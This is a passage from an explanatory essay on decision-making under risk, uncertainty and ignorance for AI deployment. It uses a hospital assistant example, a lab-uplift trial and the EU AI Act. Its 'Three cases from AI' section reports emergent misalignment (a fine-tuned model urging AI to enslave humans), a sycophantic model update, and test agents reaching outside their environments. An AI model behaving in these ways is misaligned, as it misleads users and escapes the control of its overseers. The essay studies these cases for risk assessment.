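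Intervals can also be read as betting prices. If the pharmacist's interval for more than ten admissions is 0.1 to 0.4, she will pay up to 10p for the £1 ticket and sell it for 40p or more. At prices in between she does neither. Her interval for the opposite event is 0.6 to 0.9, so she will pay up to 60p for that ticket. The bookmaker can sell her both tickets for at most 70p, and one of them is certain to pay her £1. She therefore avoids a guaranteed loss without settling on one probability for the event. Ramsey's bookmaker could guarantee her a loss only because she had to buy and sell each ticket at the same price.

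An assessor who has an interval for the probability can calculate the expected value of each option at both ends. If one option is better across the whole interval, she can choose it without settling on a single probability. If the best option changes somewhere in the interval, she needs either more evidence or a further rule for choosing.

The ends of an interval may be as hard to justify as a single figure. Someone who can't defend 0.25 as a probability may not be able to defend 0.4 as an upper limit instead of 0.45. She could start with an interval from 0 to 1, but then she might never learn anything from testing, because however many tests the system passes, an interval that wide includes some initial opinion strong enough to outweigh them. A useful interval therefore requires some judgement about which initial opinions are reasonable.

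Assessors often leave out ranges. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring software and found that 75% of results came without any estimate of variability. To show why variability matters, they use the rule of thumb that a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If two tools both average 85%, the one whose results vary more will fall below 80% more often. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range and stating whether the knowledge behind an estimate is strong, moderate or weak.

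Kutej and Rass (2026) write in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk management more generally. They criticise reducing uncertainty to single estimates, which hide the range of possible values and the assumptions behind them. But they leave the formal theory of imprecise probability out of their classification to concentrate on methods that risk managers commonly use.

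### One decision under four rules

Suppose the hospital is considering a new feature that asks every patient about herbal remedies and gives advice on them. Nobody has used it before, so there is no failure rate. The hospital can deploy it for everyone, pilot it with patients from one ward while a pharmacist reads every reply, or withhold it. The net benefit, in invented units, depends on whether the feature proves reliable:

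| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | +100 | −200 |
| **Pilot** | +40 | −20 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 |

Four common rules lead to three different choices:

| Rule | Deploy | Pilot | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −200 | −20 | 0 | Withhold |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 200 | 60 | 100 | Pilot |
| Expected value, if the chance of unreliability is 0.2 | 40 | 28 | 0 | Deploy |
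| Lowest expected value, if the chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 | −20 | 16 | 0 | Pilot |

Under the **maximin** rule, the hospital picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can do this without knowing any probabilities, but the size of the possible benefits doesn't affect its choice. If deploying the feature could gain a million units and at worst lose one, the hospital would still withhold it.

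The choice also depends on the zeros in the bottom row. The hospital has assumed that patients are no worse off without the feature, but some of them may be mixing remedies and medicines with no advice. If withholding the feature led to 30 units of harm that the hospital had left out, the worst outcome of withholding would be −30 and maximin would favour the pilot. Assessors can therefore influence the decision by treating the present situation as harmless.

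**Minimax regret.** Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the feature is reliable, deploying is best, and the regret is 60 units for a pilot and 100 for withholding. If it is unreliable, withholding is best, and the regret is 200 for deploying and 20 for a pilot. The pilot has the smallest maximum regret, at 60 units.

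The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would take can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose a manager proposes installing the feature in every hospital in the region, with a benefit of 300 if it is reliable and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. The best possible result with a reliable feature is now 300. The largest regret becomes 200 for deploying at one hospital, 260 for the pilot, 300 for withholding and 1,000 for the regional plan. The hospital would reject the manager's plan, but the proposal would lead it to deploy the feature instead of piloting it, which is hard to defend.

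**Expected value.** Write *p* for the probability that the feature is unreliable. Then:

deploy: 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p

pilot: 40(1 − p) − 20p = 40 − 60p

Deploying is better than piloting only if 100 − 300*p* is greater than 40 − 60*p*, that is, if *p* is below 0.25. A hospital relying on a single estimate of 0.2 would therefore deploy. If the true probability is 0.26, the pilot would have been better by only 2.4 units. If it is 0.4, deploying has an expected loss of 20, whereas the pilot would have had an expected gain of 16.

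If someone without evidence gives each possibility the same probability, the result depends on how they list the possibilities. With two categories, "reliable" and "unreliable", *p* is 0.5 and the hospital pilots the feature. But the hospital could divide "unreliable" into three categories: patients do not mention the remedy, the assistant confuses it with another, or the advice is wrong. With four equally probable categories, *p* rises to 0.75 and the hospital withholds the feature, even though it has no new evidence.

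Followers of Ramsey can also object that the table leaves out the value of learning. Suppose the decision covers two years. A one-year pilot reveals whether the feature is reliable, and the hospital deploys it in the second year only if it is. If the hospital deploys at once, nobody checks the replies and any problem continues for both years. With *p* at 0.2, the pilot is now worth 0.8 × 140 − 0.2 × 20 = 108, and immediate deployment is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 400 = 80. An assessor can therefore sometimes justify a cautious choice without a special rule for uncertainty, by counting the later decisions that a pilot makes possible.

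**Lowest expected value.** If the hospital can say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.4, deploying has an expected value between 70 and −20, and the pilot has one between 34 and 16. This rules out withholding, because the pilot is better at every value in the interval. It does not settle the choice between deploying and piloting, because deploying is better below 0.25 and the pilot is better above it. A further rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is again the pilot. The same rule explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. The lowest expected winnings are about $33 for A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so a player who follows the rule prefers A to B and D to C.

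This rule is less extreme than maximin, but it still considers only the unfavourable end of the interval. The hospital would make the same choice with an interval of 0.39 to 0.4, although the evidence against deploying would be much stronger. If a nervous assessor raised the upper end to 0.7, the pilot's lowest expected value would fall to −2 and the hospital would withhold the feature. Giving equal weight to both ends of the original interval gives deploying and piloting the same expected value, 25, which is the same as using a single probability of 0.25.

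Andreoletti and colleagues list several approaches that do not calculate an expected value. One is Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back from each possible future and ask whether the decision was morally acceptable given what they knew when they made it. A hospital that deployed an untested feature would struggle to defend that decision if patients were harmed, but it could defend running a pilot whether or not the feature proved harmful. The method is useful because it makes people explain their decisions, but they may disagree about what is acceptable.

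All four rules face serious objections, so an assessor would be wise to try more than one. In this example, the pilot does well under most of them, and the case for immediate deployment depends on trusting a figure below 0.25.

### The trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Biosecurity researchers worry that language models could help people with little training do dangerous laboratory work. They have identified the harm but disagree widely about how likely it is. The likelihood depends a good deal on "uplift", meaning how much more often novices succeed with a model's help.

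*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned access to both language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

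The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

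A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial lost much of its power. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Scientists usually guard more carefully against false positives than against missed effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these priorities may differ when someone has to act. If mechanics are unsure whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight unnecessarily than to take off with a faulty engine. Similarly, a reader deciding on safeguards should not treat "no significant difference" as "no difference".

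The other results point towards a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance.

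This interval can settle some decisions. Suppose a developer would pay for extra safeguards only if its model at least tripled a novice's success rate. The whole interval lies below that threshold, so the trial would count fairly strongly against paying for them, at least for the models and people it tested. If the threshold were a doubling, the interval would include values on both sides, and the developer would be in the same position as the hospital with its range of 0.1 to 0.4.

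Tests on a computer suggested a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the interval from the laboratory trial. The two results are compatible because answering questions is a different task from working at a bench, but the computer result would probably have been a very poor estimate of laboratory uplift.

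Experts also expected more from the models. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the results.

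The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Even among the forecasters who had done best on the trial, the middle half covered about a 70-fold range. Ramsey was right that people can produce a probability when asked, but an official who reads the survey still has to decide which estimate to believe.

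When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates for various hypothetical results of a future trial also covered a much narrower range than before. This looks like progress from uncertainty towards risk, but some of the agreement may have come from conformity rather than evidence about outbreaks, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

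The trial is also out of date. Its participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and a co-author, writing for METR (2026), notes that four frontier models came out while it was running. He adds that such trials may underestimate what people can do with AI in other settings, since many participants may be slow to learn to use it. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

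In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which removes part of what may have held the participants back. The analysis does not show that novices would now succeed, because nobody in it tried the better advice in a laboratory.

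No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. For a repeat in 2026, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the group with language models would succeed, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is narrow given that their earlier median was five times too high. An assessor of a current model should use a wider interval for uplift than 0.74 to 2.62, extended mostly at the top, and should say that the extra width is her own judgement.

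## Effects nobody has listed

An assessor who has no idea how often patients combine herbal remedies with a new prescription can still write down a probability interval from 0 to 1. The interval is useless for most decisions, but it refers to a particular event, and she can narrow it by asking patients what they take. Before the district nurse noticed the printouts taped inside medicine cupboards, nobody at the hospital could have written even a 0-to-1 interval about them. Ignorance therefore differs in kind from even extreme uncertainty, because an ignorant assessor has no event in mind to give an interval for.

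Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that describing an event well enough to give it a probability can take a lot of work. Doctors can ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver because medicine has definitions of liver damage, tests that detect it and systems for reporting it, which took more than a century to develop. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of the large-scale harms that advanced AI systems might cause.

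A follower of Ramsey could reply that people can bet on a broad event. The pharmacists could bet on whether the assistant will contribute to more than ten hospital admissions next year for any reason, including causes that nobody has thought of. Such a bet makes sense if somebody counts those admissions reliably. But admissions that the printouts contributed to would have been counted only if a doctor had connected them with an answer from months earlier. The bet also leaves out any harm that does not put a patient in hospital, and the pharmacists could not use it to work out what to test for.

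### The catch-all

Another reply is to add "something else" to the end of the list and give it a probability. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all. Its first weakness is that nobody can say what evidence to expect if it is true.

Suppose five people who use the assistant come to the hospital with dizziness in one week. The pharmacists have three explanations:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of five such patients in a week |
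|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedies | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong doses | 40% | 10% |
| Something else | 10% | ? |

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each explanation is the product of its two figures, divided by the sum of all three products. The probability of "something else" rises from 10% to 26% if the missing figure is 50%, and falls to 0.7% if it is 1%. The pharmacists have no grounds for choosing between these figures, since the right one depends on what the "something else" is.

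The hospital also doesn't know how severe the effects in the catch-all would be. To include them in the expected harm, it would have to multiply the 10% probability by a severity that could be a few days of dizziness or a hundred deaths.

The entry is still useful because it stops the listed explanations from adding up to 100%, and an assessor can sometimes estimate its probability from experience. If staff found an unlisted harm after introducing 6 of the hospital's last 20 software systems, 30% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one. That figure could justify a slower launch, though older systems may be a poor guide to a language model.

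In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson try to reconcile two facts. People cannot control which possibilities they are aware of, so each new one surprises them. Yet they apparently learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. The hospital's 6 in 20 is a crude record of that knowledge.

### When the list grows

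In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence shifts probability between possibilities already on the list. Discovering a new possibility, which economists and philosophers call awareness growth, requires another rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed one under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a patient has taken an out-of-date dose and says the assistant recommended it. A pharmacist thinks there is a 60% chance the assistant gave a wrong answer and a 40% chance the patient misremembered a right one. Then the nurse tells her about the printouts. Suppose she gives this new explanation 25%, a figure she cannot get from the rule. The other two then share the remaining 75% in the same ratio of three to two, so they fall to 45% and 30%.

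Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement, because a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. Suppose the pharmacist's second explanation had been the broader "the patient made a mistake", and she had doubted it because the patient quoted the assistant word for word. A patient reading from an old printout would quote the assistant word for word and still be mistaken. Once the pharmacist knows about printouts, she should find a patient's mistake more plausible relative to a wrong answer. The rule is therefore a sensible default when the discovery has no bearing on the old evidence.

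Karni and Vierø also distinguish between discovering a new consequence, a new course of action, and a new link between a known action and a known consequence. The printouts were a new link, since the hospital knew that patients could take an out-of-date dose but had not thought of the assistant as a cause. Staff can look for new links by asking how the assistant might lead to each known harm, but this will not reveal a harm that nobody has considered.

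In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend the theory to people who expect discoveries they cannot yet imagine. An observer can use the extended theory to infer from these people's choices how likely they think a discovery is and what value they assign to its unknown consequence. Suppose the hospital pays £20,000 extra for the right to cancel its contract at a day's notice, although no harm on its list would justify the price. The payment is some evidence of how much the managers fear an unlisted harm but, like Ramsey's bets, it doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

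### What a person, an organisation and everyone can miss

Ignorance can be individual as well as institutional or societal. A pharmacist may leave a harm off her list because she doesn't know about it, even though the colleague at the next desk does. An assessor who writes "no other harms known" should therefore say whom she asked.

People who rely on experts also have to consider that the experts may be wrong. Hansson imagines a report which concludes that a new medical micro-organism has a 1 in 100 million chance of becoming dangerous. The experts may regard this as a known probability, but the official who reads the report may worry much more about the possibility that they are wrong than about the 1 in 100 million. Hansson thinks that experts have sometimes called the public irrational when the public was thinking about what the experts might have missed.

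An organisation can also fail to use a warning it has received. Stirling notes that dissenters warned of damage to the ozone layer and of new ways for "mad cow" disease to spread, before anyone had formally classed either as a possible risk.

The ozone case shows how ignorance can end in stages. Manufacturers began selling CFCs for refrigerators around 1930, and later put them in spray cans. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. They wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", and at that time nobody had yet thought of one.

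A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland at the University of California, Irvine, described a hazard that arises because CFCs are so stable. Since nothing destroys them near the ground, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is intact at the end and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

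From 1974, damage to the ozone layer was an uncertainty. Scientists argued about how large it would be, and many models predicted a loss of a few per cent over several decades. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Scientists had listed the right harm eleven years earlier, but the models had left out the reactions that did the most damage, which happen on the surfaces of ice clouds in the polar stratosphere.

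### When to take unknown dangers seriously

Almost any decision could have a disastrous effect that nobody has foreseen, so nobody can act on every such possibility. Hansson gives an example where acting on one would be reasonable. Someone proposes releasing a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and will eventually replace it. Even if researchers have ruled out every specific worry, such as erosion and disease, a person could still rationally oppose the release because the worm may have bad effects that nobody has thought of.

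His counterexample is polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater might grow at the expense of ordinary water until it destroyed all life on Earth. Further work soon showed that polywater did not exist. If scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might still not know that it doesn't exist.

To separate such cases, Hansson suggests four informal criteria:

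1. *Asymmetry.* One option has to involve more unknowns than the other. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it. Releasing the earthworm involves far more unknowns than not releasing it. Hansson regards asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient.
2. *Novelty.* Unknown dangers come mainly from untested phenomena. Physicists once worried that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space already hit the Earth with the same energies or higher ones.
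3. *Limits in space and time.* Unknown effects are less urgent if they can't spread far or last long.
4. *Interference with complex systems in balance.* People may be unable to restore an ecosystem or the atmosphere after a major disturbance. Hansson adds that the same is arguably true of economies.

The table applies the criteria to two uses of the same language model:

| Criterion | Assistant on trial in one ward | Agent with internet access, released worldwide |
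|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Weak, since patients without it may follow bad advice from elsewhere | Stronger, since it can act in many places without anyone reading its output |
| Novelty | Moderate, because the model is new but the task is familiar | High if it can do things that earlier agents could not |
| Limits | One ward, and staff can switch it off | Copies of its work may remain on other people's computers |
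| Complex systems | Little effect | Possible effects on markets and shared software |

The criteria give the worldwide agent's unknown dangers much more weight than the ward's, which seems right. Novelty is the hardest criterion to judge, because a developer has no evidence comparable to the particles from space, though long use of a slightly weaker model is some evidence. People will also disagree about asymmetry, because withholding a useful AI system has unforeseen effects too. Of the criteria, the hospital has most control over the limits, because it chooses where and for how long to run the trial.

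### Estimating how much is missing

Testers can sometimes estimate how often new types of failure will appear without knowing what those failures will be. They use a method that Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Biologists use the same method to estimate what share of the animals in an area belong to species they have not yet caught.

Suppose the pharmacists read 5,000 test conversations and sort the failures into types. Fifteen of the types appear exactly once. Then

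P(next conversation shows a new type) ≈ types seen once / conversations = 15/5,000 = 0.3%

The reason is that each of the 5,000 conversations was equally likely to have come last. The last one would have shown the pharmacists a new type of failure only if that type appeared in no other conversation, which is true of 15 of the 5,000. So about six of the 2,000 routine questions on the hospital's first day should show a type of failure that did not come up in testing.

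If another five types appeared exactly twice, the estimate's 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(15 + 2 × 5)/5,000, or 0.2 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 0.1% and 0.5%. In 1956 Good and George Toulmin added a formula for the number of new types that a second test of the same size should find: the number of types seen once, minus those seen twice, plus those seen three times, and so on. If two types appeared three times and none more often, another 5,000 conversations should reveal about 15 − 5 + 2 = 12 new types.

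Like the 3/*n* limit, the method assumes that future conversations resemble the tested ones and are independent. It also depends on how the pharmacists sort failures. Suppose 12 of the 15 types were wrong doses of 12 different drugs. If the pharmacists count these as one type, only three types appear once, and the estimate falls to 0.06%. Both ways of sorting are legitimate, so a tester who reports the percentage should also publish her categories.

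The estimate also does not cover how serious the new failures will be. It includes only failures that a reader can recognise in a conversation, so it leaves out the printouts.

### Ways to lengthen the list

Developers can find new failures by paying people to look for them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) asked people to find cases that a classifier would get wrong, such as web pages with hate speech that it would pass as harmless. The reward rose with the size of the error, so people earned most when the classifier was confident and wrong. They found more errors than standard testing methods did, and many more that the classifier had made with high confidence. The errors also tended to fall into coherent groups that the classifier had missed completely, which are more useful to a developer than isolated errors.

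Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search. In their example, all the dogs in a classifier's training pictures are black, so it confidently labels white dogs as cats. Their program groups a classifier's confident predictions by similar features. It then has a person check a few cases and gradually concentrates on the groups where errors turn up. The program should find the problem after a modest number of checks if white animals form a group, but it may take much longer if the features do not include colour.

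Both papers use "unknown unknown" to mean a confident wrong answer, which is a narrower idea than ignorance. The hospital already lists wrong answers as a harm, and with these methods it would find new kinds of question that produce them.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method, called dark speculation, that could find entirely new harms. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. To move events out of the last category, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and commissions another story. The paper's precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an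 imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta.

For each type of catastrophe, the expected loss per year is its frequency λ multiplied by its average cost ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate may think of the event anyway, with probability π, so on average she underestimates the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the hospital's story is about a criminal who alters the leaflets the assistant draws on. Underwriters expect this to happen once in 50 years and to cost £5 million, which gives an expected loss of £100,000 a year. If the hospital had a one in five chance of thinking of it without the exercise, skipping the exercise would have left its estimate of yearly losses £80,000 too low on average.

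This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Nobody can check that for an event that has never happened, and if the underwriters guess too high, every new story makes the total less accurate. Separating writers from underwriters should help, because underwriters are freer to call a frightening story very unlikely when they did not write it. Vivid detail may still sway them, even though each added detail makes a story less probable.

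Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may produce stories that resemble past events or other people's stories, and that criminals may learn from whatever the agency publishes. An AI system with harmful aims might prefer actions that nobody has imagined, so they suggest keeping some stories private. The paper is a proposal with a mathematical model and reports no trial of the method on AI.

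### Three cases from AI

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the research organisation Truthful AI and his colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, about an effect they had found by accident. They fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw.

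The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also told users that AI should enslave humans and suggested dangerous activities to people who said they were bored. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for a napalm recipe, it refused, so an obvious safety test would have missed the problem.

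The researchers also fine-tuned some models on secure answers to the same requests, and other models on insecure answers to users who said they needed the code for teaching. Neither group became misaligned, so insecure code alone does not explain the effect.

As far as anyone can tell, the whole field shared this ignorance. The evidence is better than usual because the team asked AI safety researchers before publication how surprising they would find various results. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Because the survey described the results, it cannot show whether anyone would have thought of them unprompted, but it does rule out the claim that everyone had expected them all along.

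Later work has made the effect look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each question was to the harmful training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. This prediction relies on hindsight, because anyone could have measured the distances in 2024 but nobody had a reason to do so.

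Broad misalignment after narrow training is now an uncertainty. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on old case notes can list the effect and test for it, but cannot reliably estimate its probability. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the training examples in a different format, without changing their content, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect and at first found that about 40 good examples reversed it. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. Some risk analysts would still call this ignorance, because *The concept of ignorance in a risk assessment and risk management context* (2010) defines ignorance as not understanding how underlying factors influence the consequences.

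OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Researchers had been writing about this tendency, called sycophancy, for several years. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. Sycophancy was an uncertainty that OpenAI could have found in its own field's papers and tested for, whereas reading those papers would not have helped anyone foresee emergent misalignment.

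In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems several times during tests. According to Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks one agent's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI had intended. Researchers had worried for years that agents might leave their test environments, so these incidents were mostly cases of uncertainty rather than ignorance, even if nobody had listed the exact routes the agents took.

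## How AI laws, standards and developers' reports treat the three conditions

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Touzet and colleagues describe as the basis of many product safety standards, uses the same definition. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly and is mainly for organisations managing dangers to themselves.

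On a strict reading, the harm from herbal remedies would not be a risk under the Act, because the hospital's pharmacists have no probability for it. The duties in the rest of the Act are broader than its definition of risk suggests.

### What a provider has to look for

Suppose the hospital's supplier also sells the assistant in Dublin, where the Act applies, and that the assistant falls into the Act's "high-risk" class. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the supplier must do four things and keep repeating them throughout the system's life:

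1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a patient coaxing the assistant into approving extra painkillers.
3. Evaluate other risks that show up in monitoring data once the system is on sale.
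4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The risk that remains must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 gives no figure for "acceptable".

"Reasonably foreseeable" almost certainly covers uncertainty, because people can foresee an event without knowing how often it will happen. Any pharmacist, for example, can foresee that some patients won't mention a herbal remedy. So the supplier can't leave this harm out of its analysis just because the rate is unknown. It still has to estimate the risk, but Article 9 does not require the estimate to be a number, so an interval or a reasoned "unlikely" would presumably be enough.

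The testing rules suit risk better. The supplier has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. It could set a limit of 3 wrong doses in 1,000 and check whether the assistant meets it. But no test of the software can show how often patients keep quiet about a remedy. The assistant could pass every test without reducing that uncertainty, and the decision would then depend on what the supplier regards as acceptable.

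The important word for ignorance is "reasonably", which the Commission's first draft of 2021 did not apply to the risks a supplier had to identify. If another hospital has already reported printouts taped inside medicine cupboards, the supplier could have found out by asking its customers, and a court might well decide that it should have. The first step does not cover printouts that nobody has noticed, and it probably would not have covered emergent misalignment before 2025.

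How long a supplier must search is harder to settle. One possible test, taken from the law of negligence, is that the supplier should keep searching until a further search would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. To apply this test, the supplier needs some idea of how much harm remains undiscovered. Good and Turing's method can estimate how many new types of failure another 5,000 conversations would reveal, but not how serious they would be.

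### Harms that appear after release

The third step depends on monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the supplier must actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, from the hospitals that use it or other sources. One reason for this duty is that some systems continue to learn after release, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble.

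Monitoring is the Act's main provision for ignorance, and it works only if the data can reveal the harm. Logs of the assistant's replies would not have revealed the printouts. The supplier would have learned of them only if the nurse had told the hospital and the hospital had passed it on. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Monitoring based on a template that covered only the accuracy of outputs would miss harms like this one.

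The fourth step refers only to risks identified in the first. A harm that monitoring reveals would therefore become a "known" risk the next time the supplier goes through the steps. A supplier that repeated them once a year could leave patients following old printouts for months. However, Article 3 defines the purpose of monitoring as finding any need for immediate correction, so such a delay would be hard to defend.

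The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after the technical standards for suppliers fell behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

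One of the missing standards, prEN 18228, covers AI risk management and is still a draft. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The standard may therefore do more than the Act itself to determine how suppliers handle harms without probabilities.

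### Tiers without probabilities

The Act has four risk tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, as an "unacceptable" risk. High-risk uses have the duties described above, limited-risk uses must meet transparency rules, and minimal-risk uses are largely unregulated.

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) objects that the risk tiers list harms without explaining how anyone calculated their probability. Calling something "high risk" implies that someone has weighed its likelihood and severity, but legislators may only have decided which harms concern them most. Fry adds that such decisions reflect whose interests count, and that marginalised groups are easily left out. This second problem is an example of what Stirling calls ambiguity, and better probability estimates would not solve it.

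Fry also argues that "risk" is the wrong word for some AI systems because both the harms and their probabilities are unknown. The argument is stronger for uncertainty than for ignorance. One of Fry's examples is ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity. People had written about malicious use long before that, so the harm was already known and only its likelihood was unknown.

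A regulator can defend the tiers by arguing that they let it act without knowing the probability of harm. Nobody knows how often hiring software will wrongly reject people, though a wrongful rejection can clearly deprive someone of a job. If the regulator had to establish the rate first, it would need data that only the software's makers and users can collect. The high-risk tier instead makes the maker estimate that rate. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act's advance controls to the legal principles of precaution and proportionality.

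This seems to answer most of Fry's first objection well, but a rule based mainly on how bad a use could be has the same weakness as maximin, which ignores how likely the worst outcome is. It may burden a system that almost never fails while leaving alone one that does a little harm to millions of people. For example, the GPT-4o update that flattered users was released in a general chatbot, and most uses of a chatbot are not on the high-risk list.

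Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises tiers more radically, arguing that they wrongly assume people can list harms in advance and firms will not change their behaviour to suit the categories. Paz argues that firms in practice design around them. For example, the hospital's supplier might relabel its assistant "general health information" while patients continued to ask it about their tablets. Paz recommends that regulators simulate a rule's effects beforehand, then monitor them and revise the rule. The paper does not measure how much harm the tiers displace, and nobody could have measured this yet because the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

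The 2026 amendment includes a narrower kind of rule. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent. It will also ban systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has no adequate safeguards. A regulator can show that an outcome is reproducible by producing it again, without having to estimate how many users will try to generate such images.

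### The Code of Practice and the NIST framework

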